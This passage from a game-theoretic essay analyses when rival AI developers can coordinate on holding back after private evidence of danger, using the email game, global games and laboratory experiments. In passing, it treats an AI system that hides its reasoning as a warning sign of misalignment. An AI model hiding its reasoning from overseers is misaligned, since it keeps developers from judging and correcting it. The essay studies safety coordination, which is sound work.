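A confirmation may not show that B believed A's evidence. An automatic receipt, for example, shows only that an email reached B's server. De Jaegher cites the psychologist Herbert Clark, who distinguished saying "OK", which people often do without understanding, from repeating or paraphrasing what the other person said, which shows understanding. Similarly, A would learn much more if B reran A's test and sent back its own result, or gave its own estimate of the danger, than if B just sent a polite acknowledgement.

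How A should interpret silence from B depends on how often B answers warnings. In the email game, warnings and answers are equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that 5% of warnings fail to get through but 20% of answers do, perhaps because B's lawyers often block them. If A gets no answer, there is still a 79% chance that B received the warning, which is more than A needs. A can hold back without an answer, and B, knowing this, can hold back when the warning arrives. At a danger of 20%, this works as long as at least about 10.5% of answers fail. A can therefore trust a silent rival more if that rival is known to leave some warnings unanswered than if it almost always replies.

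### Shorter exchanges

If the developers can choose how they communicate, they can do better by not sending confirmations. Suppose A sends one warning when danger is high, and both sides know that B won't reply. A is 95% confident that B has the warning, well above the 67% it needs, so it can hold back. If the warning arrives, B knows that danger is high and that A is holding back, so it can hold back too. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but mutual restraint is now possible, and would be even if almost a third of warnings failed.

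In this exchange, A holds back without knowing whether B got the warning. In the email game, when A sent its message and got no confirmation, it was at most 49% confident that B had received it. Here, A learns nothing from B's silence, because B would be silent either way.

De Jaegher's results also cover exchanges with a limit on the number of messages. If racing is risk-dominant, messages affect the developers' choices in only one equilibrium, where each developer holds back only after receiving every message it could have received. The table shows what this means for A and B.

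| Maximum number of messages | Chance that both hold back when danger is high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| No limit | 0% |

A would still like one confirmation. With a single warning, A may hold back alone, and when danger is high it expects −0.30 on average, while B expects −0.05. With a warning and one confirmation, A holds back only if the confirmation arrives. This raises A's average slightly, to −0.25, but lowers B's much more, to −0.49, because B may now hold back while A, having missed the confirmation, races.

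Game theorists use a weaker version of common knowledge, called common *p*-belief, to explain why the short exchange works. Here *p* is a level of confidence, not the danger added by a racer. Something is common 95%-belief if everyone is at least 95% confident of it, everyone is at least 95% confident that everyone is, and so on. When a single warning arrives, it is common 95%-belief that danger is high. In the email game, this never becomes even common 50%-belief, however many messages arrive. A and B at 20% need common belief only at the two-thirds level, because by then both are certain of the danger and unsure only about each other.

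It is better to ask each developer a single question: how likely is it that your rival has seen the evidence, believes it and is holding back because of it? It would be a mistake to check one link at a time, asking first whether A thinks B has seen the evidence, then whether A thinks B thinks A has seen it, and so on. Someone who is 70% confident of each of two things may be only 40% confident that both are true. Morris's 1999 paper constructs cases in which each link almost always holds at a high level of confidence, yet the evidence never becomes common belief at any level above one half.

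Developers could also choose whether to send messages at all. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, study a version of the game in which messages are voluntary and costly. It has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages. In another, a single message is enough, and in others they exchange longer strings. Binmore and Samuelson test whether each habit would last in a population where people sometimes try something else. This rules out ignoring all messages, but not the longer strings. De Jaegher explains that people can get stuck with longer strings because of what they expect of each other. If B will hold back only after receiving A's third message, A has to know that it arrived.

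De Jaegher thinks people can escape this. In Binmore and Samuelson's version, a player can confirm a message only after receiving it. De Jaegher lets players send an "OK" at any time, and finds that exchanges with more than one confirmation then fail the usual tests for a reasonable equilibrium. Suppose two people are arranging to meet at a cinema. Someone who plans to stay at home has no reason to pay for a message, so an unexpected message must come from someone who plans to go. The other person should take it as a sign of goodwill and go too.

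This doesn't carry over to A and B. In de Jaegher's game, a person who stays at home gains nothing by getting the other to go out. If the good film is at the cinema, the person at home gets nothing whatever the other does, and if it is on television, they do better when the other stays at home too. But a developer that races is better off if its rival holds back, so even one that has already decided to race would be glad to send a friendly message.

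### Who sends the warning

The single warning works only because, in the game, A's computer can't send it when danger is low. If A could send a false warning, it would do so even at a danger of 2%, because it will race anyway and gets 0.8 if B holds back but −0.4 if B races. B would then learn nothing from the warning and would go back to its starting estimate, an average danger of 7.4%, which is low enough that B races whatever A does. For B to believe it, the warning has to contain something A couldn't have produced if danger were low. A statement from A's chief executive doesn't meet that standard, though a test that B can run for itself may come closer.

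Someone other than A could also send the warning. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (Dimitri, 2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, instead of one player learning first and telling the other. If messages are reliable enough, the players can then coordinate without either having to know that the other has heard. How reliable the messages must be depends on the payoffs.

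Suppose the mediator sends A and B one message each when danger is high, and each message has an independent 5% chance of failing. A developer that receives its message is 95% confident that its rival received one too, so it can hold back. Both hold back about 90% of the time when danger is high. That is slightly less often than with a single warning from A, because two messages have to arrive. But the mediator doesn't gain when B slows down, so B has less reason to suspect a false alarm. At a danger of 20%, the arrangement can work if fewer than a third of messages fail. At 15%, where developers need 83% confidence, it can work if fewer than 17% fail.

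The standards body that Hassabis proposed might act as a mediator of this kind, provided it sent its findings to every laboratory at the same time. If it told only the developer whose system it had tested, that developer would be in A's original position.

### Rules agreed in advance

According to Morris and Shin, the unravelling depends on the generals deciding whether to attack only when the moment comes, and on each caring more about his own division's losses than about the other's. Removing either condition makes coordination possible.

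If A and B could bind themselves beforehand, A would agree to hold back whenever it found high danger, and B would agree to hold back whenever it received A's warning. When danger is high, A would then expect a payoff of −0.30 and B −0.05, compared with −4 each if they race. But the agreement must still bind A when it gets no confirmation and believes, correctly, that racing is better for it, so a policy that A's board can change that afternoon isn't enough.

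The developers could instead share the losses. At a danger of 20%, a developer that races alone gets −1 and its rival gets −6. If the racer had to pay its rival 2.5, both would end up with −3.5, which is better than the −4 each gets when both race. A developer would then do better to hold back even if it were certain that its rival was racing. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, partly because the restrained developer would have to prove that the other had raced.

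### Late warnings and separate meetings

A warning that is certain to arrive can cause the same trouble if nobody knows how long it will take. Morris and Shin give an example in which a message takes either no time or a short fixed time, with equal probability, and the generals have no shared clock. Morris had already concluded more generally, in *Co-operation and Timing* (1995), that players who can't perfectly synchronize their actions never achieve the best equilibrium in coordination games of this kind.

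Suppose A's warning reaches B's leadership either immediately or a month later, and B plans to hold back as soon as it gets the warning. On the day A sends it, A thinks there is an even chance that B has started holding back. A needs to be two-thirds confident of this before it holds back too, so it waits a month, when it can be sure. But B doesn't know how long the warning took to arrive. If it took a month, A is about to start holding back, and if it arrived immediately, A won't start for another month. B therefore has only even odds that A is starting, so it waits too. A then has to wait another month, and the delays continue in this way, so neither ever starts. If the danger were 30%, even odds would be enough, and both could start immediately.

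A warning that names a date would fix this, as long as both sides agree on what day it is and every warning arrives within a month. If A writes on 1 February that it will hold back starting 1 March, both know by 1 March that the warning has arrived, and both know that the other knows.

Other obstacles are harder to remove. The abstract of Morris (2002) reports that coordination can still fail when messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. It adds that the failure "may be" robust to players choosing whether to communicate. An earlier version, the discussion paper *Faulty Communication*, makes that last claim without the "may be". Binmore and Samuelson's single-message equilibrium is therefore encouraging but probably not a general solution.

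The result about meetings matters because there are more than two frontier developers. Suppose A briefs B on Monday and C on Tuesday, and B and C then speak on Wednesday. All three have heard about the finding, but A may not know that B and C spoke, or what they made of the finding. Each additional meeting that leaves a developer out gives that developer something new to be uncertain about. Briefing all three together would leave them much less uncertain.

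## Working out how strong private evidence must be

In the email game, only A could test for danger, and B depended on A's messages. Real rivals each have their own systems, tests and logs. Suppose A and B each estimate *p* from their own evidence, and neither sees the other's estimate. Because their systems are similar, the estimates will usually be close but almost never identical. If the payoffs allow restraint and messages might not get through, each developer has to decide how high its own estimate must be before it holds back.

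Economists call this a global game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. They proved that when two players have two choices each and the error becomes very small, both make the risk-dominant choice. Economists have since used the idea to explain bank runs and currency crises, as Morris and Shin (2000) describe in *Global Games*, a survey of the field.

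Suppose A's and B's estimates each have a typical error of 2 percentage points, so that about two thirds of estimates fall within 2 points of the truth. Suppose also that the errors are independent, and that before testing neither developer had reason to think one level of danger more likely than another. Each developer's best guess of the danger is then its own estimate, and it thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The two estimates typically differ by about 2.8 points because both contain errors.

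### Reasoning from both ends

A developer whose private reading of the danger is below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer with a reading of 11% will hold back only if it is 97% confident that its rival will too. But it thinks there is a 36% chance that its rival's reading is below 10%, in which case the rival will certainly race. It can be at most 64% confident, so it races too.

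As a developer's estimate of the danger rises, it becomes more confident that its rival's estimate is above 10%, and it needs less confidence to hold back. Its confidence equals the confidence it needs when its own estimate is about 13.4%. Below that, a developer races even if it expects its rival to hold back at every estimate above 10%.

The rival can work this out as well. So a developer that reads 14% knows that its rival will race at any reading below 13.4%, not just below 10%. It thinks there is a 58% chance that its rival reads above 13.4%, but it needs to be 87% confident to hold back, so it races. The threshold below which both race rises again, to 15.8%, and the argument repeats.

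The same reasoning works downward from 40%, above which a developer holds back whatever its rival does. A developer that reads 38% will hold back if it is at least 7% confident that its rival will. It thinks there is a 24% chance that its rival reads above 40% and will therefore hold back, so it holds back too.

| Round of reasoning | Both race below | Both hold back above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 40% |
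| 1 | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| Limit | 25% | 25% |

The lower line keeps rising until it reaches 25%. A developer whose estimate falls exactly on the line thinks there is an even chance that its rival is below it and racing. If the line is below 25%, even odds aren't enough to make restraint worthwhile, so that developer races and the line moves up. At 25% even odds are just enough, and the upper line stops there for the same reason. The cutoff is therefore 25%. Each developer races if its estimate is below the cutoff and holds back if it is above, and the argument rules out any other pattern of choices.

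### Better tests don't move the cutoff

The size of the error affects how quickly the lines move but not where they meet. If the typical error were half a point instead of 2 points, the lower line would reach only 11.2% in the first round and would take 17 rounds to pass 20%, instead of five. The line would still end up at 25%, because a developer on it sees a 50% chance that its rival is below it, however accurate the tests are.

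Two developers that both measure the danger at 20% will race, even if their tests are excellent. Mutual restraint would be an equilibrium if the danger were common knowledge, but a tiny error in each test is enough to remove that equilibrium. With an error of 2 points, a developer that measures 20% thinks there is only a 4% chance that its rival's measurement is above 25%, and it would need to be 67% confident of that to hold back.

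Developers A and B can agree about the danger and still race. Suppose their estimates are typically off by 0.3 of a percentage point, and both estimate the danger at 20%. Each is then 99% sure that the danger is above 10%, where the prisoner's dilemma ends. Each is also 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on for ten levels. But Morris and Shin show that estimates like these never produce common belief at any confidence level above one half, because wherever the line is drawn, a developer whose estimate falls on it is unsure which side the other's estimate is on. A and B need common belief at a confidence level of two thirds to hold back.

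A developer can find its best choice without going through all these rounds. It can estimate the danger, assume that its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, and do whatever is best at those odds. Morris and Shin call this the Laplacian choice, after the mathematician Laplace, who proposed treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. The even odds are only a shortcut, since a developer that reads 20% should be almost certain that its rival will race, but they lead to the same choice as the full argument.

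Developers wouldn't reliably fix the problem by telling each other their estimates of the danger. Morris and Shin find that players can report truthfully and achieve the best outcome if a player who makes the safe choice doesn't benefit when the other takes the risk. But a developer that races, which is the safe choice here, does benefit when its rival holds back, so it has the same reason to exaggerate its estimate as to promise restraint. Some announcements might still be partly informative.

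### The range where private evidence fails

Between 10% and 25%, then, developers with only private evidence race, although mutual restraint is possible and better for both. At 24%, each gets −4.8 from racing instead of 0 from mutual restraint.

A's answers to the two questions for a developer's leadership, 10% and 40%, quickly give this range. The cutoff is their midpoint, 25%, and private evidence fails between the first answer and the cutoff, or from 10% to 25%. A greater fear of falling behind raises the second answer, which widens the range.

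The 25% cutoff applies to a developer's estimate of the danger, not to the true danger. When the true danger is close to the cutoff, errors in the estimates can put A and B on different sides of it. The table shows how often this happens when the typical error is 2 percentage points.

| True danger | Both race | Only one holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 23% | 71% | 27% | 3% |
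| 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 27% | 3% | 27% | 71% |
| 30% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

At 25%, half of the outcomes leave one developer holding back alone, and that developer loses 6.5. More accurate tests would help here by making split outcomes rarer. At 23%, however, they would make the developers race more consistently.

The same rule gives a similar pattern in other models. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the key quantity is the highest chance of disaster that unsafe development can build up to. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, only mutual racing is stable when that chance is below about 51.5%, only mutual safety is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in between. With that game's payoffs, a player that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe would switch to safety at about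 66%. Private evidence would therefore fail between 51.5% and 66%, even though both players would be better off with mutual safety.

Roussel and colleagues say that diplomatic trust and signals of intention determine the outcome in their Trust world, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. That is reasonable if the states share all their information. But if each relies on its own slightly different assessment, the global game suggests that both would race in the lower part of the Trust world, as they do in Preemption.

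### If nothing would make a developer stop alone

The downward argument works only if there is a level of danger at which a developer would hold back even if its rival raced. For A and B, that level is 40%. Roussel and colleagues' model also has such a level, which they call the unilateral break threshold. But if a second racer adds no danger, no such level exists.

The upward argument still works. With that change to the example, it moves the line below which both developers race up from 10% to 50%, where restraint becomes the better choice if the rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Without an upper threshold, however, no matching argument works downward. Holding back above 50% is an equilibrium, but so is racing at every estimate. The missing threshold therefore makes the prospects for restraint worse. Private evidence must indicate a greater danger before it could work, and even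 very strong evidence might not be enough.

Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, offer some reason to expect the risk-dominant choice anyway. They examine a two-player game with noisy signals in which neither choice is ever best regardless of what the other player does. Making the risk-dominant choice at every signal is robust, meaning that every game with slightly different beliefs has an equilibrium close to it. For A and B, that would mean racing below 50% and holding back above it. But the other equilibrium is still possible, so two developers who both expected a race could still race at 60%.

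Liability could create the missing threshold. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, no player would otherwise stop alone, but players no longer deploy dangerous systems at an expected loss if liability reaches twice the loss that the catastrophe itself would cause them. A company would have to expect to pay that liability even after a catastrophe, which may be hard to arrange if the catastrophe destroys the company or the courts.

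The upward argument also needs a starting point. If it were common knowledge that *p* was at least 10%, neither developer would have to worry that its rival had a lower estimate, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium at every estimate. Racing at estimates below 25% would also be an equilibrium, and the robustness results favor it. But publicly agreeing on a minimum danger would make restraint possible, and it might be easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

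### When the developers share some evidence

Two developers may use the same benchmark, hire the same contractors or train their systems in similar ways, so their tests could be wrong in the same direction. This doesn't change the cutoff. If a flaw in a shared benchmark adds 3 points to both estimates, both developers will overestimate the danger, but each will still think its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. The argument holds as long as some difference between the two estimates remains.

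Evidence that both developers can see can shift the cutoff, because it gives each a reason to expect the other's estimate to be higher or lower than its own. Suppose that before testing, A and B share a forecast that *p* is 10%, with a typical error of 10 points. Each then runs its own test, with a typical error of 2 points, and combines the result with the forecast. A developer whose combined estimate is 25% suspects that its test came out too high and that its rival's estimate is probably lower. It therefore needs stronger evidence, and the cutoff rises to about 28%. If the shared forecast were 40%, the cutoff would fall to about 22%.

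The forecast barely changes either developer's estimate, because the private test is much more accurate. It affects their choices mainly by changing what each expects the other to think. If the common view in the industry is that the danger is small, a company that believes it has found something alarming should expect its rival to be harder to convince than its own evidence would suggest. If shared evidence is accurate enough compared with private tests, mutual restraint and mutual racing both become equilibria again, so publishing evidence can make restraint possible.

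### Developers who read the same finding differently

A and B may see similar results but disagree about what they mean. A might treat a system that hides its reasoning as a serious warning, while B treats it as a training flaw. Suppose A consistently puts the danger 10 percentage points higher than B, and both know this. When the errors are small, A's cutoff rises to about 30% and B's falls to about 20%, so both start holding back at the same finding.

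With these payoffs, both developers race if the average of their two estimates is below 25%, and both hold back if it is above. If A estimates 32% and B estimates 16%, the average is 24% and both race, even though A's own estimate is well above 25%. If B instead estimates 20%, the average is 26% and both hold back. This follows from the risk-dominance rule for games in which the players have unequal payoffs. Morris and Shin explain that Carlsson and van Damme's result also covers these games. The average determines the outcome only when both estimates are between 10% and 40%. A developer whose estimate is below 10% races whatever its rival thinks.

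If A doesn't know how B interprets such findings, their disagreement adds error to A's guess about B's estimate. As long as B is equally likely to be more or less worried than A, the cutoff stays at 25%. It also stays there if one developer has much better tests, because a developer at the cutoff still thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. In a three-player example from Morris and Shin, two players have far more accurate information than the third, but all three players' cutoffs converge to the same value as the error shrinks.

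A worried developer therefore can't make restraint safe just by improving its own tests. It would do more good to find out how its rival interprets the same evidence, or to persuade the rival to interpret it differently.

### More than two rivals

With several developers, each one needs to consider how many of the others will race. When the errors are independent and everyone has the same payoffs, a developer at the cutoff thinks every number of racing rivals is equally likely. With two rivals, for example, it thinks none, one or both will race with probability one-third each.

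How adding developers affects the cutoff depends on how much damage one racing rival can do. If the loss from falling behind is proportional to the share of rivals who race, the cutoff stays at 25% for any number of developers. But if a single racing rival can take the lead and impose the full loss of 4, restraint works only if everyone holds back, so the cutoff rises with each additional developer.

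| Developers | Cutoff if one racing rival is enough to cause the full loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 32.5% |
| 6 | 35% |

The second assumption seems closer to how people in the industry describe their position, since each company worries about its least careful competitor. Under this assumption, the number of developers that any arrangement must include also matters. Leaving out a small laboratory does little harm if it has no chance of taking the lead, but leaving out a capable one can raise the cutoff for everyone else.

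These figures assume that the developers are alike. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a global game with many players and many possible actions still has a single outcome as the error becomes very small, provided each player's incentive to take a higher action rises with the others' actions. But that outcome may depend on details of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, in which the result depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information. If one AI company is much larger than its rivals, the cutoff might likewise depend on who has the better tests. It might also change if developers can choose among more than two speeds.

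### Could other doubts lead to restraint?

The main objection to the 25% cutoff is that it comes from one particular kind of uncertainty. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that other small changes to beliefs can produce other outcomes. A choice is rationalizable if a player could make it while believing that everyone else is also choosing sensibly. At a danger of 20%, racing and restraint are both rationalizable when everything is common knowledge. The paper proves that a slight change in the players' beliefs can make either one the only rationalizable choice. The changed beliefs can agree almost exactly with the original ones through as many levels of beliefs about others' beliefs as one likes, and differ only at higher levels.

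In the email game, developers who would hold back at a danger of 45% also hold back at 30%, because each doubts what the other knows. With less reliable messages, they can hold back even at 20%. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 45% or 20%, A's computer sends a message only when it is 20%, and the computers lose 60% of messages. If A gets no confirmation, it thinks there is a 71% chance that B heard nothing and is holding back. A holds back if that chance is at least 67%, so it does, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

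Weinstein and Yildiz also use an example from Morris and Shin that is based on shared forecasts. Suppose A and B share a forecast of 30% with a typical error of 2.5 points, then run private tests with a typical error of half a point. The cutoff falls to about 17%, so two developers whose tests both read 20% would hold back. If the shared forecast were 20%, the cutoff would be about 33%, and two developers whose tests both read 30% would race. In both cases, each developer's final estimate is within half a point of its own reading.

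*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) provides the best defense of the risk-dominant choice. It calls an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs almost always match the original game's has an equilibrium with nearly the same behavior, however the players get their information. In nearly all games with two players and two choices, exactly one equilibrium is robust, and if there are two equilibria in which players don't randomize, it is the risk-dominant one. Mutual restraint is therefore robust at a danger of 30%, but at 20% only mutual racing is.

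The two results are compatible because they define a small change differently. Kajii and Morris ask how likely an unusual situation was before anyone received any information. They wouldn't count the email game with the 45% danger as close to a game in which the danger is known to be 20%, because the danger is 20% only half the time. They wouldn't count the game with the shared forecast of 30% as close either, because a single test would then come out at 20% only about once in 20,000 times, and both developers' tests would almost never do so. Weinstein and Yildiz look only at what the players believe once they have their information, and ask whether an observer could tell two situations apart.

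Kajii and Morris's approach suits a situation that players have met many times, with known odds. Two companies interpreting the first serious signs of misalignment aren't in that situation, since nobody has published reliable error rates for the tests and the developers may not agree on how likely danger was to begin with. Weinstein and Yildiz think that cases without a commonly known starting point are widespread, and their objection has some force here. An observer who knows only that A and B both read 20% can't be certain that they will race.

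It is much easier to construct a realistic chain of doubts that starts from a rival who sees no danger than one that starts from a rival who would stop alone. Many people in the industry say that the danger from any one company's next system is small, and few companies have ever said what evidence would make them stop while their competitors continued. The chain that leads to restraint has to start from a rival who would stop alone, and developers must be uncertain enough to keep thinking they might face one. For now, 25% is therefore a sensible prediction for developers with only private evidence and no strong shared forecast, but not a precise threshold.

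Penta (2013) argues that Weinstein and Yildiz's test is often unnecessarily demanding because it assumes that nothing about the payoffs is common knowledge. The test requires each choice to be best in some possible situation, whatever the other developer does. Restraint never meets this requirement if a second racer adds no danger, because racing is then always the best reply to racing. Both developers racing at every estimate is therefore an equilibrium whatever they believe. No change in their beliefs can make restraint the only sensible choice, so the objection offers no route to restraint, although some beliefs can still rule restraint out.

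Playing the game repeatedly doesn't settle the argument either. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the same conclusion to repeated games. Almost any average payoff that the players could achieve, and that is no worse than each could guarantee itself, is the only rationalizable one under some slightly changed beliefs. Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) gives conditions under which results of this kind hold when players move over time, so theorists are still working out how widely the objection applies.

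Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, changes the game in a way that gives a more encouraging result. He supposes a very small chance that a player can only ever make one choice, which might be the one that is best for everyone. An ordinary player can then imitate such a player by making the good choice for one round and accepting the loss. The other player concludes that the first will keep making that choice, and joins in. With enough rounds, the two players' average payoff gets as close as one likes to the best possible.

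At a danger of 20%, A or B would lose little by holding back first. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets −6 instead of −4, but it gains 4 in every later round if the rival follows. In larger groups, one player holding back may not be enough to get the others to follow. With four players, Rasmusen's argument requires some chance, however small, that some of the others are also committed to the good choice. It also requires every player to see what the others did in each round, so a developer can't set an example by holding back in secret.

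## Adjusting the prediction for how people actually reason

The 25% cutoff and the failure of the email game both depend on developers following a long chain of reasoning about each other to its end. Real people stop much sooner. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite earlier experiments in which people couldn't get past about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. A developer that stopped after three rounds of the global-game argument would know only to race below about 18% and hold back above about 32%. In between, it would have to guess. Economists have run experiments with similar games to see what people choose.

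### Private and public information in the laboratory

Heinemann and colleagues ran 25 sessions of 15 people each, with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The students chose repeatedly between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one. The risky option paid a larger amount if enough of the 15 chose it, and nothing otherwise. That amount varied from one decision to the next, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option. In the harder version, ten of the 15 had to choose it when it paid 40.

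The second option represents restraint, because it is better for everyone if enough people choose it and worse for those who choose it if too few do. In 13 sessions, everyone saw the exact payoff and knew that the others saw it. In the other 12, each student saw a private number that could be up to 10 points above or below the true payoff.

Nearly all the students settled on a cutoff, choosing the cooperative option whenever its payoff was high enough. A lower cutoff means a student was more willing to cooperate.

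| Version | Lowest payoff at which cooperation helps | Global-game cutoff | Average cutoff, private numbers | Average cutoff, public numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option pays 20, fewer people needed | 20 | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| Safe option pays 20, more people needed | 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| Safe option pays 50, fewer people needed | 50 | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| Safe option pays 50, more people needed | 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |

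With private numbers, the students behaved roughly as the theory predicts when the safe option paid 20, and cooperated more readily than predicted when it paid 50. Public numbers made them slightly more willing to cooperate, lowering the payoff at which cooperation began to succeed by about 2.5 points in a game where payoffs spanned 80. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes the differences in behavior as small.

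Students in the public sessions chose as if each thought every other student was about two-thirds likely to cooperate. Heinemann and colleagues got this figure by fitting it to the data and warn that it still needs an independent test. A needs that same confidence in B when the danger is 20%. If A and B had public evidence and were as optimistic as these students, their cutoff would fall from 25% to 20%.

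We can do the same calculation roughly for the private sessions if we ignore the errors in the students' numbers. The cutoffs in the four versions then imply that students put the chance of each other student cooperating at between 34% and 60%, with an average of about one half. For A and B, those beliefs would put the cutoff between 22% and 30%, and the average belief would put it at about 25%.

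Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, studied pairs, which are closer to the case of A and B. Each of 176 students played 50 rounds, each time with a partner drawn at random from a group of eight. The cooperative option paid 80 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, while the safe option paid between 50 and 90. When the safe option paid only 50, a student needed to be about two-thirds confident that the partner would cooperate, much like A at a danger of 20%.

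Students who knew the safe payoff exactly cooperated 62% of the time at that level. Students who had only a noisy private signal cooperated 33% of the time when they saw the lowest signal, and only 12% by the last rounds. The global game predicts this low cooperation, but the students took about 30 rounds to reach it. In the first five rounds, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The students' comments suggest that they gave up on cooperation after earning nothing from it a few times, and that none of them worked through the theory.

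Cabrales and colleagues also tried a version in which students lost less from a wrong choice. A student who played safe also did better if the partner cooperated, as a racing developer does when its rival holds back. With private signals, students cooperated 73% of the time at the lowest signal. After 50 rounds, four of the eight groups had settled on the safe option and two on cooperation, while the other two were still split. A and B are closer to this version because their losses from a wrong choice, 2 and 1, are small compared with the gap of 6 between mutual restraint and restraining alone.

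The global game therefore describes experienced players with a lot to lose from each mistake better than it describes beginners, such as two AI companies facing their first serious warning.

### More accurate private information

In theory, more accurate tests don't move the 25% cutoff. In the laboratory, Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found that accuracy shifts people's cutoffs in the opposite direction from the theory's predictions. As private information became very precise, people came close to the outcome that was best for everyone instead of the risk-dominant one. Szkup and Trevino suspect the cause is a bias in how people judge each other's likely choices, which they call sentiment.

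Heinemann and colleagues had already guessed that behavior would change smoothly as private errors shrink. On that view, two developers with excellent tests would act much as if their results were public. If A and B followed the pattern that Szkup and Trevino found, very accurate tests would lower their cutoff from 25% towards 10%, where mutual restraint first becomes an equilibrium. But signs of misalignment are hard to turn into a precise estimate of danger, so developers are unlikely to have tests that accurate soon.

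Experiments have given conflicting results on how people combine private and shared evidence. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people rely too much on their own information when the outcome depends on someone else's choice, but not when they decide alone. But Cabrales and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Camille Cornand in which players relied more on a public signal than on a private one. A shared forecast that the danger is low might therefore raise the cutoff by more or less than the three points calculated earlier.

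Developers who read the same finding differently may also depart from the theory. Global-game theory predicts that if developer A puts the danger at 32% and developer B at 20%, both hold back. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024), players with unequal payoffs more often made the choice that would be best if the other player were equally likely to choose either option. If A and B did the same, A would hold back and B would race, which is A's worst outcome. A therefore shouldn't rely on its own higher estimate of the danger to make B hold back.

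### How many messages people need

Real people do much better than the email game predicts. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) cites experiments by Colin Camerer, by Terri Kneeland and by Kyle Thomas and colleagues on close variants of the two generals problem. Many participants chose the equivalent of attacking after a limited number of messages.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports a larger experiment that shows where people stop worrying. In it, 680 people recruited online and 122 students in Denmark played a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. If both arrive before nine, they want to meet for coffee in the canteen. If either arrives at nine or later, both should go to their offices. Meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to the office,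 and ending up in different places is far worse than either.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the other will arrive before nine. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both will, but can't be sure that the other knows it, because a colleague who arrives at 8:50 wouldn't know. Earlier arrivals leave a similar doubt, one step further removed each time, just as each additional email does. The only plan that guarantees they never end up in different places is for both to go to the office every time.

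Very few participants did this. At 8:40 about 90% went to the canteen, and at 8:50 about half did. When one of the pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time. The online players started with a bonus of $10 each and kept an average of $2.36. If both players in a pair had always gone to the office and said they were certain of it, each would have kept $9.80. Even the students who played up to 30 rounds didn't learn to do so.

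Afterwards, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before nine, though some may have used the term loosely. When asked what time two colleagues could safely agree on for going to the canteen, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is none.

Bolander and colleagues interpret this as people mistaking a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge. But going to the canteen at 8:40 was sensible given what others did. The colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30, when nearly everyone went, or at 8:50, when half did, so the chance of meeting was about 70%. Both players were penalized if they ended up in different places, so a roughly even chance of meeting was enough to justify going. Developers need more confidence than that when the danger is 20%.

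Suppose A and B behaved like these participants in the email game at a danger of 20%. A developer that knows about the danger but isn't sure its rival does is like someone arriving at 8:50, and holds back half the time. Once it knows that both know about the danger, it holds back 90% of the time. If B has received A's warning but heard nothing more, it can be 69% confident that A is holding back, just above the 67% it needs to hold back too. If A instead raced whenever it got no confirmation, B's confidence would fall to 44%, B should race too, and the email-game argument would start again. Coordination after one or two messages therefore depends on neither developer expecting the other to reason too carefully.

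Public announcements still help. Bolander and colleagues summarize earlier experiments, on subjects such as business partnerships, charity and helping strangers, which consistently found that people choose differently after a public announcement than after private messages, even messages that tell them what the other person knows. Some of the studies also found that people struggle to distinguish levels of shared knowledge.

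Making information public probably mattered less in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment with students because everyone in the private sessions knew that the others had information about the same payoff. Private messages can leave people unsure whether the others have heard anything. The canteen game suggests that this first doubt is what stops people, and A and B have the same doubt when each keeps its own test logs.

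### Why it can make sense to stop counting

Two kinds of theory explain why people coordinate after a few messages. In one, people lose count of the messages. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, calls this rough induction, meaning that players use the chain of reasoning but don't or can't carry out every step. A developer's leaders, for example, might remember only that they have discussed the danger with their rival at length.

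Suppose A stops counting once its computer has sent three messages, and B knows this. If A's third message arrives, B knows that A has reached the point where it holds back, so B holds back too. A is 95% confident that its third message arrived, which is enough for A to hold back. When danger is high, both then hold back 77% of the time, even if only A stops counting.

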